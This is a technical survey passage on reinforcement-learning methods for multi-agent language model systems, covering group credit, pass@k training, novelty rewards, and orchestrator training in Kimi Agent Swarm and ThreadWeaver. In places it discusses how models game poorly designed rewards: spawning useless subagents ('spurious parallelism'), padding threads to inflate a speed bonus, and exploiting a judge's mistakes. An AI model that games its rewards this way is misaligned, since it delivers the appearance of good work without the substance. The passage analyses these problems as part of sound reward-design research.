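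Methods still rarely assign exact credit to individual messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, classified 84 works up to May 2026 and found 23 that assign rewards or credit to whole agents and two that assign them to messages. Of those two, only C3 estimates what would have happened with a different message.

### Scoring attempts in groups

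When instances make separate attempts at one problem, credit can be estimated with less compute by using subsets of the attempts. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts and credits each with its score minus the average, so an attempt gets the same credit whether it repeats the others or complements them.

*Set reinforcement learning* gives one score to a whole group of attempts. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for language models. The model first makes $N$ attempts, and the algorithm forms groups of $n$ attempts from this pool. A group's *advantage* is its score minus the average score of all the groups. Each attempt is then credited with the average advantage of the groups that contain it. Eight attempts are enough to form 70 different groups of four, so the model doesn't need to make any more.

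Four attempts form six possible pairs, and a pair scores 1 if at least one of its attempts is correct and 0 otherwise. If only attempt A is correct, the three pairs containing A score 1 and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.5. A pair's advantage is its score minus this average, and an attempt's credit is the average advantage of the pairs that contain it. A's credit is therefore 0.5. Each wrong attempt belongs to one pair with A and two without, so its credit is $(0.5-0.5-0.5)/3\approx-0.17$. The table compares these credits with ordinary ones, leaving out the rescaling that GRPO usually adds.

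| Correct attempts out of four | Ordinary credit, correct | Ordinary credit, wrong | Group credit, correct | Group credit, wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If three of the four attempts are correct, every pair contains a correct one, so training stops increasing the share of correct attempts. Ordinary training would keep increasing it until all four were correct, even if that meant making them all alike.

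The middle row also shows the advantage of using subsets over simple marginal contributions. If two of the four attempts are correct, removing either one leaves the other, so every attempt has a marginal contribution of 0 and the batch has no effect on the model. In groups of two, a correct attempt is sometimes paired with an incorrect one, so it still gets a credit of 0.17.

Orney and colleagues also calculate that when each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average credit is $(1-p)^n$ for a correct attempt and $(1-p)^n-(1-p)^{n-1}$ for a wrong one. The gap is $(1-p)^{n-1}$, the probability that the other $n-1$ attempts all fail. This is also the average difference reward for a correct attempt and its chance of being rewarded under the exclusive rule. So group scoring and difference rewards change the weights in the same direction on average, and the choice between them again depends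 on noise.

### Training on pass@k

The score in that example is a standard measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It is a natural team score for instances working on a problem with a reliable test, such as a proof that a computer can check. On a single problem with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

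Ordinary training follows $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves a problem in one attempt. For a single problem, training on pass@k follows the same direction and changes only the step size. With $k=8$, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets 61 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. Training therefore focuses less on problems the model already solves reliably. Pass@k does not reward two correct attempts for using different methods.

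Pass@k encourages a division of labor when the model can't tell which of several hypotheses is right. Suppose an error message comes from cause A in 60% of programs and from cause B in 40%, the programs look identical, and each instance can test only one cause. Training on single attempts leads every instance to test A, so two instances succeed 60% of the time, no more often than one. Training on pass@2 leads each instance to test A with probability 0.6, and the pair then succeeds 76% of the time. However, the success rate for a user who runs only one instance falls from 60% to 52%.

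Several groups have trained models directly on this objective, including Tang and colleagues (2025) and Walder and Karkhanis (2025). *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) covers max@k, the version for graded work, in which the score is the best result among $k$ attempts.

Orney and colleagues' experiment shows why ordinary training may prepare a model poorly for running as many instances. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems and other benchmarks. With 32 or more attempts per problem, the base model solved more problems than the version trained with GRPO. Training had improved single attempts but lost the rarer approaches that extra attempts would have found.

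Orney and colleagues' own method, Poly-EPO, improved pass@k by up to 20%. It scores each group of attempts by the fraction that are correct multiplied by a measure of how many different strategies the group uses, rather than by pass@k itself. A wrong attempt can therefore receive positive credit if it is unusual. When the researchers used the same judgments of strategy but gave each attempt a separate bonus for being unusual, the trained model again fell behind the base model at large numbers of attempts. This comparison helps isolate the effect of scoring groups.

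### Attempts that are useful together

Pass@k assumes somebody can recognize the correct attempt. For many tasks nobody can, so another instance has to read the attempts and write a combined answer. A wrong attempt may then be valuable, for example if it sets up the right equation but makes an arithmetic mistake at the end.

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to attempt problems and to combine attempts into new answers. For each problem, the model makes eight separate attempts. The algorithm draws four groups of four from these attempts, and the model writes four combined answers for each group. The algorithm rewards only the combined answers. A group's score is the average reward of its four answers, and each original attempt gets the average advantage of the groups it was in. Under pass@k, a wrong attempt never gets positive credit on average, but here it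 does if the groups that contain it tend to produce correct answers.

Assigning the credit takes little extra compute, because the 16 combined answers are also used to train the model to combine attempts. The credit is rough, because the algorithm samples only four of the 70 possible groups. An attempt appears in two groups on average, and about 6% of attempts appear in none and receive no credit.

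Hamid and colleagues compared SPIRAL with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model and allowing each method 98,304 tokens per problem in training. When the trained models made many separate attempts without combining them, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra attempts into solved problems. In another test, the models started with eight attempts and repeatedly combined them in groups of four. SPIRAL's results were up to 13.5% higher (the abstract gives 15%). The two methods did about equally well when the model made one long attempt, or when the most common answer among several attempts was taken as the final answer.

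The gain from combining is hard to attribute to better division of labor, since GRPO never trained the model to combine attempts. A run that trained only the combining step would have separated the effect of learning to combine from the effect of dividing labor. The result for separate attempts is better evidence because it involved no combining, and it suggests that group credit left the model with a more useful spread of attempts. Hamid and colleagues also found that the model's word choices stayed more varied during training than with GRPO, but they did not count how many different approaches the attempts used. They also did not train a model on pass@k alone, so it is unclear whether rewarding the combined answer spreads attempts any better than rewarding a group for containing one correct attempt.

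## Rewards for novelty and diversity

Rewards based on the team score encourage instances to differ only when the difference changes the result. Useful differences can be rare or take a lot of resources to test, so some developers also reward difference directly. An early version rewarded a model for working in parallel without checking whether the work differed, and much of it repeated the same ideas in different words.

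### Paying for parallel paths

In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pause during a mathematics problem, write two or more separate lines of reasoning, or *paths*, summarize them and continue. In one version, the model wrote each path without access to the others, so the paths resembled instances starting from the same context.

When rewarded only for correct answers, this version used parallel paths in just 13.6% of its solutions. The researchers therefore added a bonus in two of every ten training steps. In those steps, a correct answer earned 1.2 if the solution contained parallel paths and 1.0 if it didn't, and anything else earned −1. The share of solutions with parallel paths rose to 63.0%, but average accuracy on four mathematics tests barely changed (46.8%, versus 47.1% without the bonus). Rewarding parallel paths throughout training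 raised their use to 80.3% and cut accuracy to 43.5%.

The bonus may be more useful as a temporary measure. When Zheng and colleagues dropped it after 200 training steps and rewarded only correctness from then on, accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at 25.6%. This was a relative improvement of 42.9% over ordinary training, but a peak on 30 problems is weak evidence.

This reward does not require the paths to differ, since two copies of the same argument earn the same 1.2 as two different arguments. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* examined 1,156 pairs of paths from a reproduction of the model. GPT-5 mini rated the similarity of 61.8% of the pairs at 0.9 or higher out of 1. In one example, the model had to count the complex numbers that satisfy $z^5=\bar z$. It made an error before it started the parallel paths, and both paths repeated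 the error and confirmed the wrong answer.

The paper attributes this to the reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Because all the paths come from the same policy, training strengthens whichever line of reasoning most reliably leads to a correct answer, and every path drifts towards it. An appendix acknowledges that this argument doesn't make the collapse inevitable. The opposite can also happen. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, like the two possible causes of an error message in the pass@k example. If the paths use different methods, one of them is always right, but the summary still has to pick it. Training on the final answer alone favors using both methods if the summary picks the right path more than 60% of the time, and using A twice if it does so less often.

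The parallel paths may also resemble each other because they check the same answer. Zheng and colleagues found that the paths moved towards the end of the solution during training, as the model increasingly found an answer first and then used the paths to check it.

### Measuring difference

A reward for difference needs a measure of it, and the cheapest is word overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two texts, their *Jaccard distance* is

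$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The distance between two texts is 0 when they use the same words and 1 when they share none. Differences in length distort it. If one solution uses 50 distinct words and a longer version of the same argument uses those 50 and 150 more, the distance is 0.75. The paths in the Parallel-R1 reproduction had average distances of 0.53 to 0.58, even though the judge rated most pairs as nearly identical.

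Embeddings compare meaning and are less sensitive to wording. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how well embedding similarity tracks differences in method. They took pairs of solutions from the most and least similar thirds and asked another model whether each pair used the same mathematical approach. The model's answers agreed with the embeddings on 83.9% of the pairs. Most disagreements were among the similar pairs, 22.8% of which the model judged to use different approaches, so a reward based on embeddings would treat some new methods as duplicates. The test also left out the middle third, where mistakes are probably more common.

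When a model acts through commands or settings, software can count exact repeats. This catches an agent that opens the same drawer twice, but not two proofs that differ only slightly. A model can also judge whether two ideas differ, as GPT-5 mini did above. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* used such judgments only for evaluation, because a judge is expensive to run during training and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

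### Rewarding different openings

The paper's remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking, uses a much simpler measure. It compares only the first token of each path. The total reward is

$$R=r_{\text{correct}}+0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.1\,r_{\text{diverse}},$$

where the first two terms are 1 for a correct answer and for properly formatted parallel paths, and 0 otherwise. The third is the fraction of pairs of paths that start with different tokens. With two paths, it is either 0 or 1. As in Parallel-R1, the extra terms apply in only two of every ten training steps.

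A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a different opening may lead to a different method. Independent paths are more likely to earn the bonus if the model spreads its probability over more openings, so the reward encourages that spread.

A diversity reward that compares the first token of each path raised the average of seven accuracy measures to 51.3, from 49.3 for the Parallel-R1 reproduction. The largest gain was in the share of AIME24 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which rose from 37.1% to 43.3%, or about two more problems out of 30. Another table in the same paper gives 40.2% for what appears to be the same setting, which would halve the gain. Comparing the first two to four tokens instead of one gave averages between 49.5 and 51.2. All of these beat the version with no diversity reward, though some did so narrowly. A reward based on the Jaccard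 distance between whole paths lowered the average to 47.8.

When models get many attempts at each problem, the diversity reward seems mostly to recover performance lost by training on parallel paths. With 256 attempts at each AIME25 problem, the Parallel-R1 reproduction solved 50.9%, the version with the diversity reward solved 57.0%, and a model trained to reason along a single path solved 56.0%.

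The new paths shared fewer words, with average distances of about 0.9, and the judge also found them more varied. But one of the paper's own examples shows that a path can open differently and still use much the same math. On the same problem about complex numbers, one path solves $r^5=r$ by factoring. The other starts with a geometric interpretation and then relies on the same equation, $r^4=1$. The model gets the right answer this time because it computes the angles correctly after the paths have finished.

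### Counting repeated actions

In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded variety in actions. They trained an agent to work in up to four copies of a simulated household or science laboratory, all starting in the same state. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each copy it wants to use and sees all the results. It succeeds if any copy reaches the goal. Because a single instance plans for all the copies, it can give each a different action without having to break symmetry, as separate instances must.

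Suppose the agent acts in $n$ copies. Let $c_i$ be the number of times it has repeated the chosen action in copy $i$, and $w$ the number of actions repeated across copies in the current step. The reward for varied actions is

$$R_{\text{action}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha^{c_i}+\omega^{w},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are at most 1, so repeats normally shrink the reward. A second reward, $R_{\text{transition}}$, does the same for combinations of a state and an action. Trying a door again after finding the key repeats an action, but the combination is new. The step's score $R$ is the average of the two rewards and can't exceed 2.

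This score then adjusts the credit for success. Let $A$ be the credit for the whole run, which is positive if the run did better than the average of its group. Each step receives

$$\begin{cases}A\,R & \text{if } A>0,\\ A\,(2-R) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a successful run with $A=1$, a step with no repeats earns 2 and a step with a score of 1.5 earns 1.5. In a failed run with $A=-1$, the same steps earn 0 and −0.5. Novelty can't make the reward for a step in a failed run positive, but a step with no repeats isn't penalized, even if it was useless.

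The trained agent, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 98.2% of household tasks and 61.4% of science tasks. The best competing method, which used one environment at a time, scored 91.6% and 47.5%. Little of this improvement came from the diversity rewards. An agent trained without them scored 97.5% and 60.6%, less than one point lower on each benchmark, though Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as significant. An agent that had only imitated examples of parallel exploration scored 95.7% and 58.9%. On the science tasks, removing just one of the two rewards lowered the score more than removing both, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

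The rewards made the agent repeat itself less but had a small effect on success, possibly because the imitation stage had already taught it enough variety. The method requires copying an environment and trying several actions from the same starting point, which is rarely possible with a live website or a customer's database.

### Ranking novelty below agreement

Zhou and colleagues studied training in which a model has no answer key and must learn from its own attempts. An earlier method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reaches it. Each round of training makes that answer more common, so a correct minority answer can gradually disappear.

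Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but uses novelty to rank the attempts on each side of it. For each problem, the model makes 64 attempts and takes the most common answer. It then trains on 32 of the attempts. The algorithm compares embeddings of the reasoning in each one and calculates

$$u_i=1-\tfrac12\,(\bar s_i+m_i).$$

Here $\bar s_i$ is the attempt's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest attempt on either side. The second term lowers the score of near-copies. An attempt with $\bar s_i = 0.9$ and $m_i = 0.98$ gets a novelty score of 0.06, while one with $\bar s_i = 0.7$ and $m_i = 0.8$ gets 0.25.

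The algorithm rescales the scores on each side of the vote so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Calling the rescaled score $\tilde u_i$, the reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the attempt agrees with the majority},\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it disagrees},\\ -1 & \text{if it has no valid answer}.\end{cases}$$

The least original majority attempt therefore earns 0.5 and the most original minority attempt earns −0.5. This prevents the model from earning more by inventing strange answers, although a correct minority answer still gets a negative reward. The rescaling can also give small differences in wording a large effect, because one majority attempt earns 0.5 and another earns 1 even if all of them are nearly identical.

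Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with TTRL across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests. EVOL-RL raised single-attempt accuracy by 5.3 points on average and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts by 11.8 points. To preserve variety, it also rewards randomness in token choice and lets rare, successful attempts change the weights more.

A test that removed only the novelty score isolates its effect better. The table gives the percentage of AIME24 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts, after training on a different set of math problems.

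| Training | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---:|
| None | 32.4 |
| Majority vote only (TTRL) | 28.0 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 27.0 |
| EVOL-RL | 43.2 |

This is the clearest evidence that a novelty reward can help instances collectively solve more problems. The effect was smaller when training used AIME24 itself. There, removing novelty lowered the figure from 40.9 to 35.6, and removing either of the other measures lowered it further.

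EVOL-RL also preserved more correct alternatives. Between steps 40 and 105 of one run, the share of wrong majority votes where at least one other attempt was correct rose from 45.3% to 55.5%, while with TTRL it fell from 45.1% to 38.3%. Longer reasoning may explain some of the difference, since the average EVOL-RL response grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens over those steps while TTRL's got slightly shorter.

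The model's successful methods became only somewhat more varied. A judge compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and found different approaches in 11.1% of pairs before training and 22.2% afterwards. These estimates are rough because there were only 25 pairs before training and 51 afterwards, but most correct attempts still seem to have used the same approach.

### Repeated research proposals

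Research ideas are closer to the hypotheses that a group of instances might divide among themselves. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest ways to improve language model training, and rewarded each idea by how well it worked when another model implemented it. An idea that failed to run received no reward.

The model learned to suggest simple changes that would run. In one of the two research settings, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were of two common types: swapping one normalization method for another, or averaging saved versions of a model. By round 68, 119 of the 128 were. The average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend. A research team usually cares more about its best idea than its average one, so most of these repeats were probably wasted.

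Si and colleagues then tried penalizing similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the early rounds and stopped, so the result is only weak evidence against such penalties.

They also tried steering models through the prompt, without changing the weights. Each later round asked for some completely new ideas and some improvements on earlier successes. With GPT-5, three rounds of 80 ideas produced a better result than 240 independent ideas. The comparison doesn't show how much the request for novelty contributed, because the model could also build on what had worked.

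Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used more detailed rules against repetition. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the training of small language models. Testing a proposal takes a full training run, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted most of the results from records of earlier experiments. The model wrote eight proposals at a time, and each received a reward as follows:

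- A new, workable proposal earns its predicted gain plus a diversity bonus. The bonus depends on $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of proposals in the batch that pursue the same general direction.
- A proposal that repeats a past experiment or the existing setup earns 1 less than the worst new proposal in the batch.
- A proposal that repeats an earlier one in the same batch earns at most zero.
- A proposal that can't be implemented earns −6, the lowest possible predicted gain.

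The algorithm detects repeats by comparing the resulting implementations, so rewording a proposal doesn't make it count as new. Because the order within a batch is arbitrary, the rule for repeats within a batch gives proposals with a positive predicted gain the same average reward as the equal-share rule.

In some batches, a promising proposal also earns a novelty bonus of

$$\frac{0.2\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1+N}},$$

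where $\sigma$ is the spread of predicted rewards in the batch and $N$ is the number of times the same change has come up before on that task. The bonus starts at $0.2\sigma$, halves after three earlier appearances and halves again after 15. It applies only in batches from which the researchers choose proposals to test for real.

In real training runs on standard language models, the average gain from four proposals rose from −7.94 to 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and the best of four rose from 11.39 to 23.40. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals averaged 6.51. The best result improved along with the average, unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment. But Lin and colleagues never removed the repetition rules or the bonuses to measure their effect, and the two experiments differ in many other ways.

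The rules also did not prevent the model from favoring one idea. For one family of models, the share of proposals that included a particular change to the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) rose from 7% to 78%. In later tests, 93% of the proposals with that change improved the result. Some of this convergence was therefore justified, although eight proposals that share a good idea may still provide less information than eight different ones.

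### When novelty is a poor substitute for contribution

Repeating a familiar method can help more than trying a new one. Suppose a familiar method solves a problem half the time and one attempt is already under way. If successes are independent, a second attempt with the same method raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. A new method that works 5% of the time raises it only to 52.5%, yet a novelty reward would favor it. But if attempts with the familiar method succeed or fail together, a second one adds nothing, and the new method is the better choice. Novelty rewards are therefore most useful when similar attempts make the same mistakes.

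Credit based on the effect on the team score would distinguish these cases, but a novelty score does not. A novelty score also doesn't measure whether a new idea is good, so it has to be combined with some measure of quality, and the right balance is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues prove that a range of weights works in a simple case, where the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, plus $\lambda$ times the average difference between two attempts. If the largest possible difference is $D$, any positive $\lambda$ below $1/(2D)$ makes the best policy use every correct approach and no wrong ones. This is because moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from a wrong attempt to a correct one gains $\varepsilon$ in correctness and loses at most about $2\varepsilon\lambda D$ in diversity, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

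That guarantee relies on all the correct approaches being worth the same. In the two-bug game, suppose each instance earns the full value of its bug, plus a bonus $b$ if the other instance chose differently. If $b$ is 0.4 or less, both still take the larger bug, because the bonus doesn't make up for the difference in value. Above 0.4, the equilibrium probability of taking the larger bug is

$$p=0.5+\frac{0.2}{b}.$$

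This reaches the best value, 0.625, when $b=1.6$, the combined value of the two bugs. A designer who doesn't know the bugs' values can't set the bonus correctly, and a bonus that is too large draws instances to worthless tasks. With $b=2$, for example, an instance would earn 2 for fixing a harmless typo that the other instance had ignored, but only 1.8 on average for fixing either bug.

EVOL-RL ranks novelty below agreement. Similarly ranking novelty strictly below value keeps instances from choosing the typo, but it also sends both instances to the larger bug, because novelty then only breaks ties between tasks of equal value.

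## Orchestrators trained to split work

An orchestrator assigns tasks to all the instances, whereas the rewards described so far leave each instance to choose its own. In the two-bug game, it can send one instance to the larger bug and another to the smaller, which achieves the full coverage of 1.6 without random choices or a bonus for being different. But the orchestrator has to be good at dividing problems. A developer can try to get that skill through prompting, or can train the orchestrator with rewards based on the results of its divisions.

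Zhang's survey calls Kimi the clearest public example of such training. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator gives parts of a task to *subagents*, instances that each do one part and report back. According to Moonshot's announcement, each task can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. In an example from Kimi's introduction to the feature, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The orchestrator defines the niches, then creates 100 subagents to search them in parallel.

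### Training only the orchestrator

According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, Moonshot updates only the orchestrator's weights during training. The subagents run on saved versions of the model that stay fixed, and the training algorithm treats their reports like pages returned by a search engine. To save computing, Moonshot began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later. In Moonshot's tests of the finished system, both the orchestrator and the subagents run on K2.5.

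Moonshot froze the subagents because the final score doesn't show where a mistake was made. When an answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have left something out when dividing the work, or a subagent may have misread a page. Zhang treats this as a basic obstacle to training orchestrators, because the outcome of a run often doesn't show whether starting a subagent was a good decision.

Training the orchestrator and subagents at the same time would make it harder for the orchestrator to learn how to split work, because a division that failed earlier in training might succeed once the subagents have changed. If untrained subagents handle narrow assignments badly, the orchestrator could also learn to stop giving them any, and they would never get the practice they need.

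Even when the subagents are frozen, their results vary from run to run. Suppose a good division of the work leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. If the orchestrator tries each once, the good division scores higher in only 36% of cases, the two tie in 48%, and the poor one scores higher in 16%. Running each division several times with fresh subagents would show more reliably which is better, but it takes more computing. The method C3, which replaces one message in a run and replays what follows, could do this for the message that assigns the tasks.

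Frozen subagents never learn to write the reports an orchestrator needs, and the orchestrator adapts to their particular weaknesses. If the subagents get lost in long assignments, the orchestrator learns to give short ones, and it may keep doing so after better subagents replace them.

### What the reward pays for

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}.$$

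The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the finished result. Used alone, it can lead to what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. Suppose it answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time when working alone but 50% of the time with subagents, because it doesn't yet split the work well. If it is rewarded only for correct answers, it learns to stop using subagents, even if practice would have raised that 50% to 80%.

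The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. In this example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the average reward for dividing the work to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone, so the orchestrator would keep practicing delegation. But it could collect the bonus by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ is meant to prevent this by rewarding the orchestrator according to the share of subagents that complete their assignments.

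Moonshot gradually lowers the bonus weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts. Permanent bonuses would distort decisions the orchestrator had already learned to make well. On an easy question that it answers correctly 95% of the time alone and 90% with subagents, a permanent bonus of 0.2 for using subagents would raise their expected reward to 1.10, compared with 0.95 for working alone. Permanent bonuses would also keep rewarding trivial assignments.

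Like the bonus for parallel paths in Parallel-R1, these bonuses don't require the work to differ. Five subagents that run the same search earn as much as five that run different ones. Once the bonuses are gone, duplicates earn nothing extra, but the orchestrator could keep starting them if they don't hurt the result. Whether they hurt it depends on how Moonshot limits the orchestrator's time.

### Counting the longest chain of steps

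Moonshot measures time in *critical steps*. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel. A stage takes as long as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right).$$

Suppose a task requires reading 60 pages, one per step, and then writing an answer in one more step. An orchestrator working alone needs 61 steps. If it spends one step starting three subagents that each read 20 pages in parallel, the total is 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 steps. Splitting the pages into 40, 10 and 10 takes 42 steps, and if all three subagents read all 60 pages, the total is 62.

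Moonshot's limit on critical steps gives the orchestrator an incentive to avoid overlap. With three subagents and a limit of 22 steps, every page that two of them read leaves another page unread, and the quality of the result falls. The incentive disappears when the orchestrator can start more subagents. Six subagents with 20 pages each could read every page twice and still finish in 22 steps. Moonshot's general training includes a reward for using fewer tokens, but the swarm formula has no such term. A developer who wants to save computing as well as time would have to penalize total work.

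The training tasks also favor dividing the work. Moonshot wrote prompts that call for searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files. An orchestrator working alone has trouble finishing these tasks within the limits. The prompts don't tell it to use subagents.

Accuracy and the number of parallel subagents both rose during training. The increase in subagents is weak evidence that dividing the work helped, because the reward encouraged using more subagents early in training. The test results are more informative.

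### What the swarm gained

On WideSearch, which tests collecting large tables of facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0 and K2.5 alone scored 72.7. The score combines the completeness and accuracy of the entries. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the speedup was larger at higher target scores. On Moonshot's internal test, the swarm scored 58.3 and K2.5 alone scored 41.6, but Moonshot had designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

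BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, showed the largest gain, from 60.6 to 78.4. Much of that gain may have come from better use of memory. K2.5 alone scored 74.9, about four-fifths of the improvement, when it discarded its history whenever its context became too full. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, because each subagent keeps its own notes and returns only what the orchestrator needs.

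These comparisons don't hold the total amount of work equal. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so a swarm with ten subagents could take over 1,000 steps. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of having subagents, which would require testing an orchestrator that only has instructions in its prompt.

Moonshot's later models scored higher on BrowseComp. Zhang reports that K2.6 raised the maximum to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and Claw Times reports that it scored 86.3 in swarm mode. The July 2026 announcement of Kimi K3 reports a score of 90.4 with a context of one million tokens, but doesn't mention a swarm for that result.

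| Model and setup | BrowseComp score |
|---|---:|
| K2.5 alone | 60.6 |
| K2.5 alone, discarding its history when full | 74.9 |
| K2.5 swarm | 78.4 |
| K2.6 swarm | 86.3 |
| K3, one-million-token context | 90.4 |

The last row suggests that BrowseComp is a poor test of dividing labor. It doesn't show that long contexts make swarms unnecessary, because K3 is a much larger model. Moonshot still uses subagents for other work, including an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents running at once. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* reports that Agent Swarm now runs on K3, though Moonshot has published no new capacity figures for it. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, a further trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes its strengths as coding, financial analysis, 3D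 creation and software security.

Moonshot also says that the swarm structurally avoids groupthink. That is plausible when the subagents have different assignments, as with the YouTube niches. It is less convincing for another Moonshot example, in Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, where 20 subagents independently write alternative endings to the same novel. Copies with similar instructions tend to converge even in separate contexts, so the orchestrator would have to give each writer a different premise.

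### A capped reward for speed

Moonshot rewards speed indirectly, by limiting critical steps, while *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes speed in the reward itself. *ThreadWeaver* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to divide its own reasoning on math problems. The model outlines independent subtasks, works on each in a separate thread that can't refer to the others, and then continues with all the results in view. Unlike Moonshot, Lian and colleagues train the planning and the threads together and give every part of a solution the same credit.

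A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of

$$\min(0.5\,\eta,\;0.2),\qquad \eta=1-\frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number of tokens along the longest path through the solution, which determines how long the user waits, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number in all the threads. Lian and colleagues capped the bonus so that the model wouldn't sacrifice accuracy for speed.

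The formula provides another reason for a cap. A redundant thread increases the total without lengthening the longest path, so $\eta$ goes up even though the answer arrives no sooner. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens that must come in sequence and 600 that the model can divide:

| What the model does with the 600 tokens | Longest path | Total tokens | Bonus without cap | Bonus with cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
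| Writes them in one thread | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides them between two threads | 700 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Writes them all in each of two threads | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Writes them all in each of ten threads | 1,000 | 6,400 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Without a cap, each further copy would raise the bonus toward 0.5. The cap removes nearly all the gain from a third copy, but a second copy still earns more than honestly dividing the work, even though only dividing it saves time. Comparing the longest path with the length of an ordinary solution to the same problem would fix this, because copies would then earn nothing.

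The model may not have discovered how to split work on its own, because it began training on 959 solutions in which GPT-5 had identified parts that could run independently. After training, it averaged 71.9% accuracy on six math benchmarks, close to the 72.2% of the ordinary reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Lian and colleagues report speedups, measured in tokens, of 1.14 times on AIME24 and 1.53 times on Minerva Math.

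A small bonus can dominate training if the algorithm rescales it. GRPO usually divides each attempt's credit by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose every attempt at a problem is correct, but half receive a reward of 1.10 and half receive 1.12. After rescaling, the credits are −1 and +1, the same as if half the attempts had been wrong. Lian and colleagues found that this made training favor speed at the expense of accuracy, so they left out the division.

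### Comparing orchestrators

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models specifically as orchestrators. Its 400 problems are of eight types, including downloading sets of files, diagnosing failures from system logs and filling in tables from the web. The orchestrator can't use tools, answer by itself or see all of the material, so it has to create subagents. It chooses a model for each one from a pool that is the same for every orchestrator.

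These rules make how the work is split matter more. The ten orchestrators' scores varied widely. The table shows five of the orchestrators, with all scores out of 100.

| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | File downloads | Failure diagnosis | Web tables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 40.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
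| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 25.2 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

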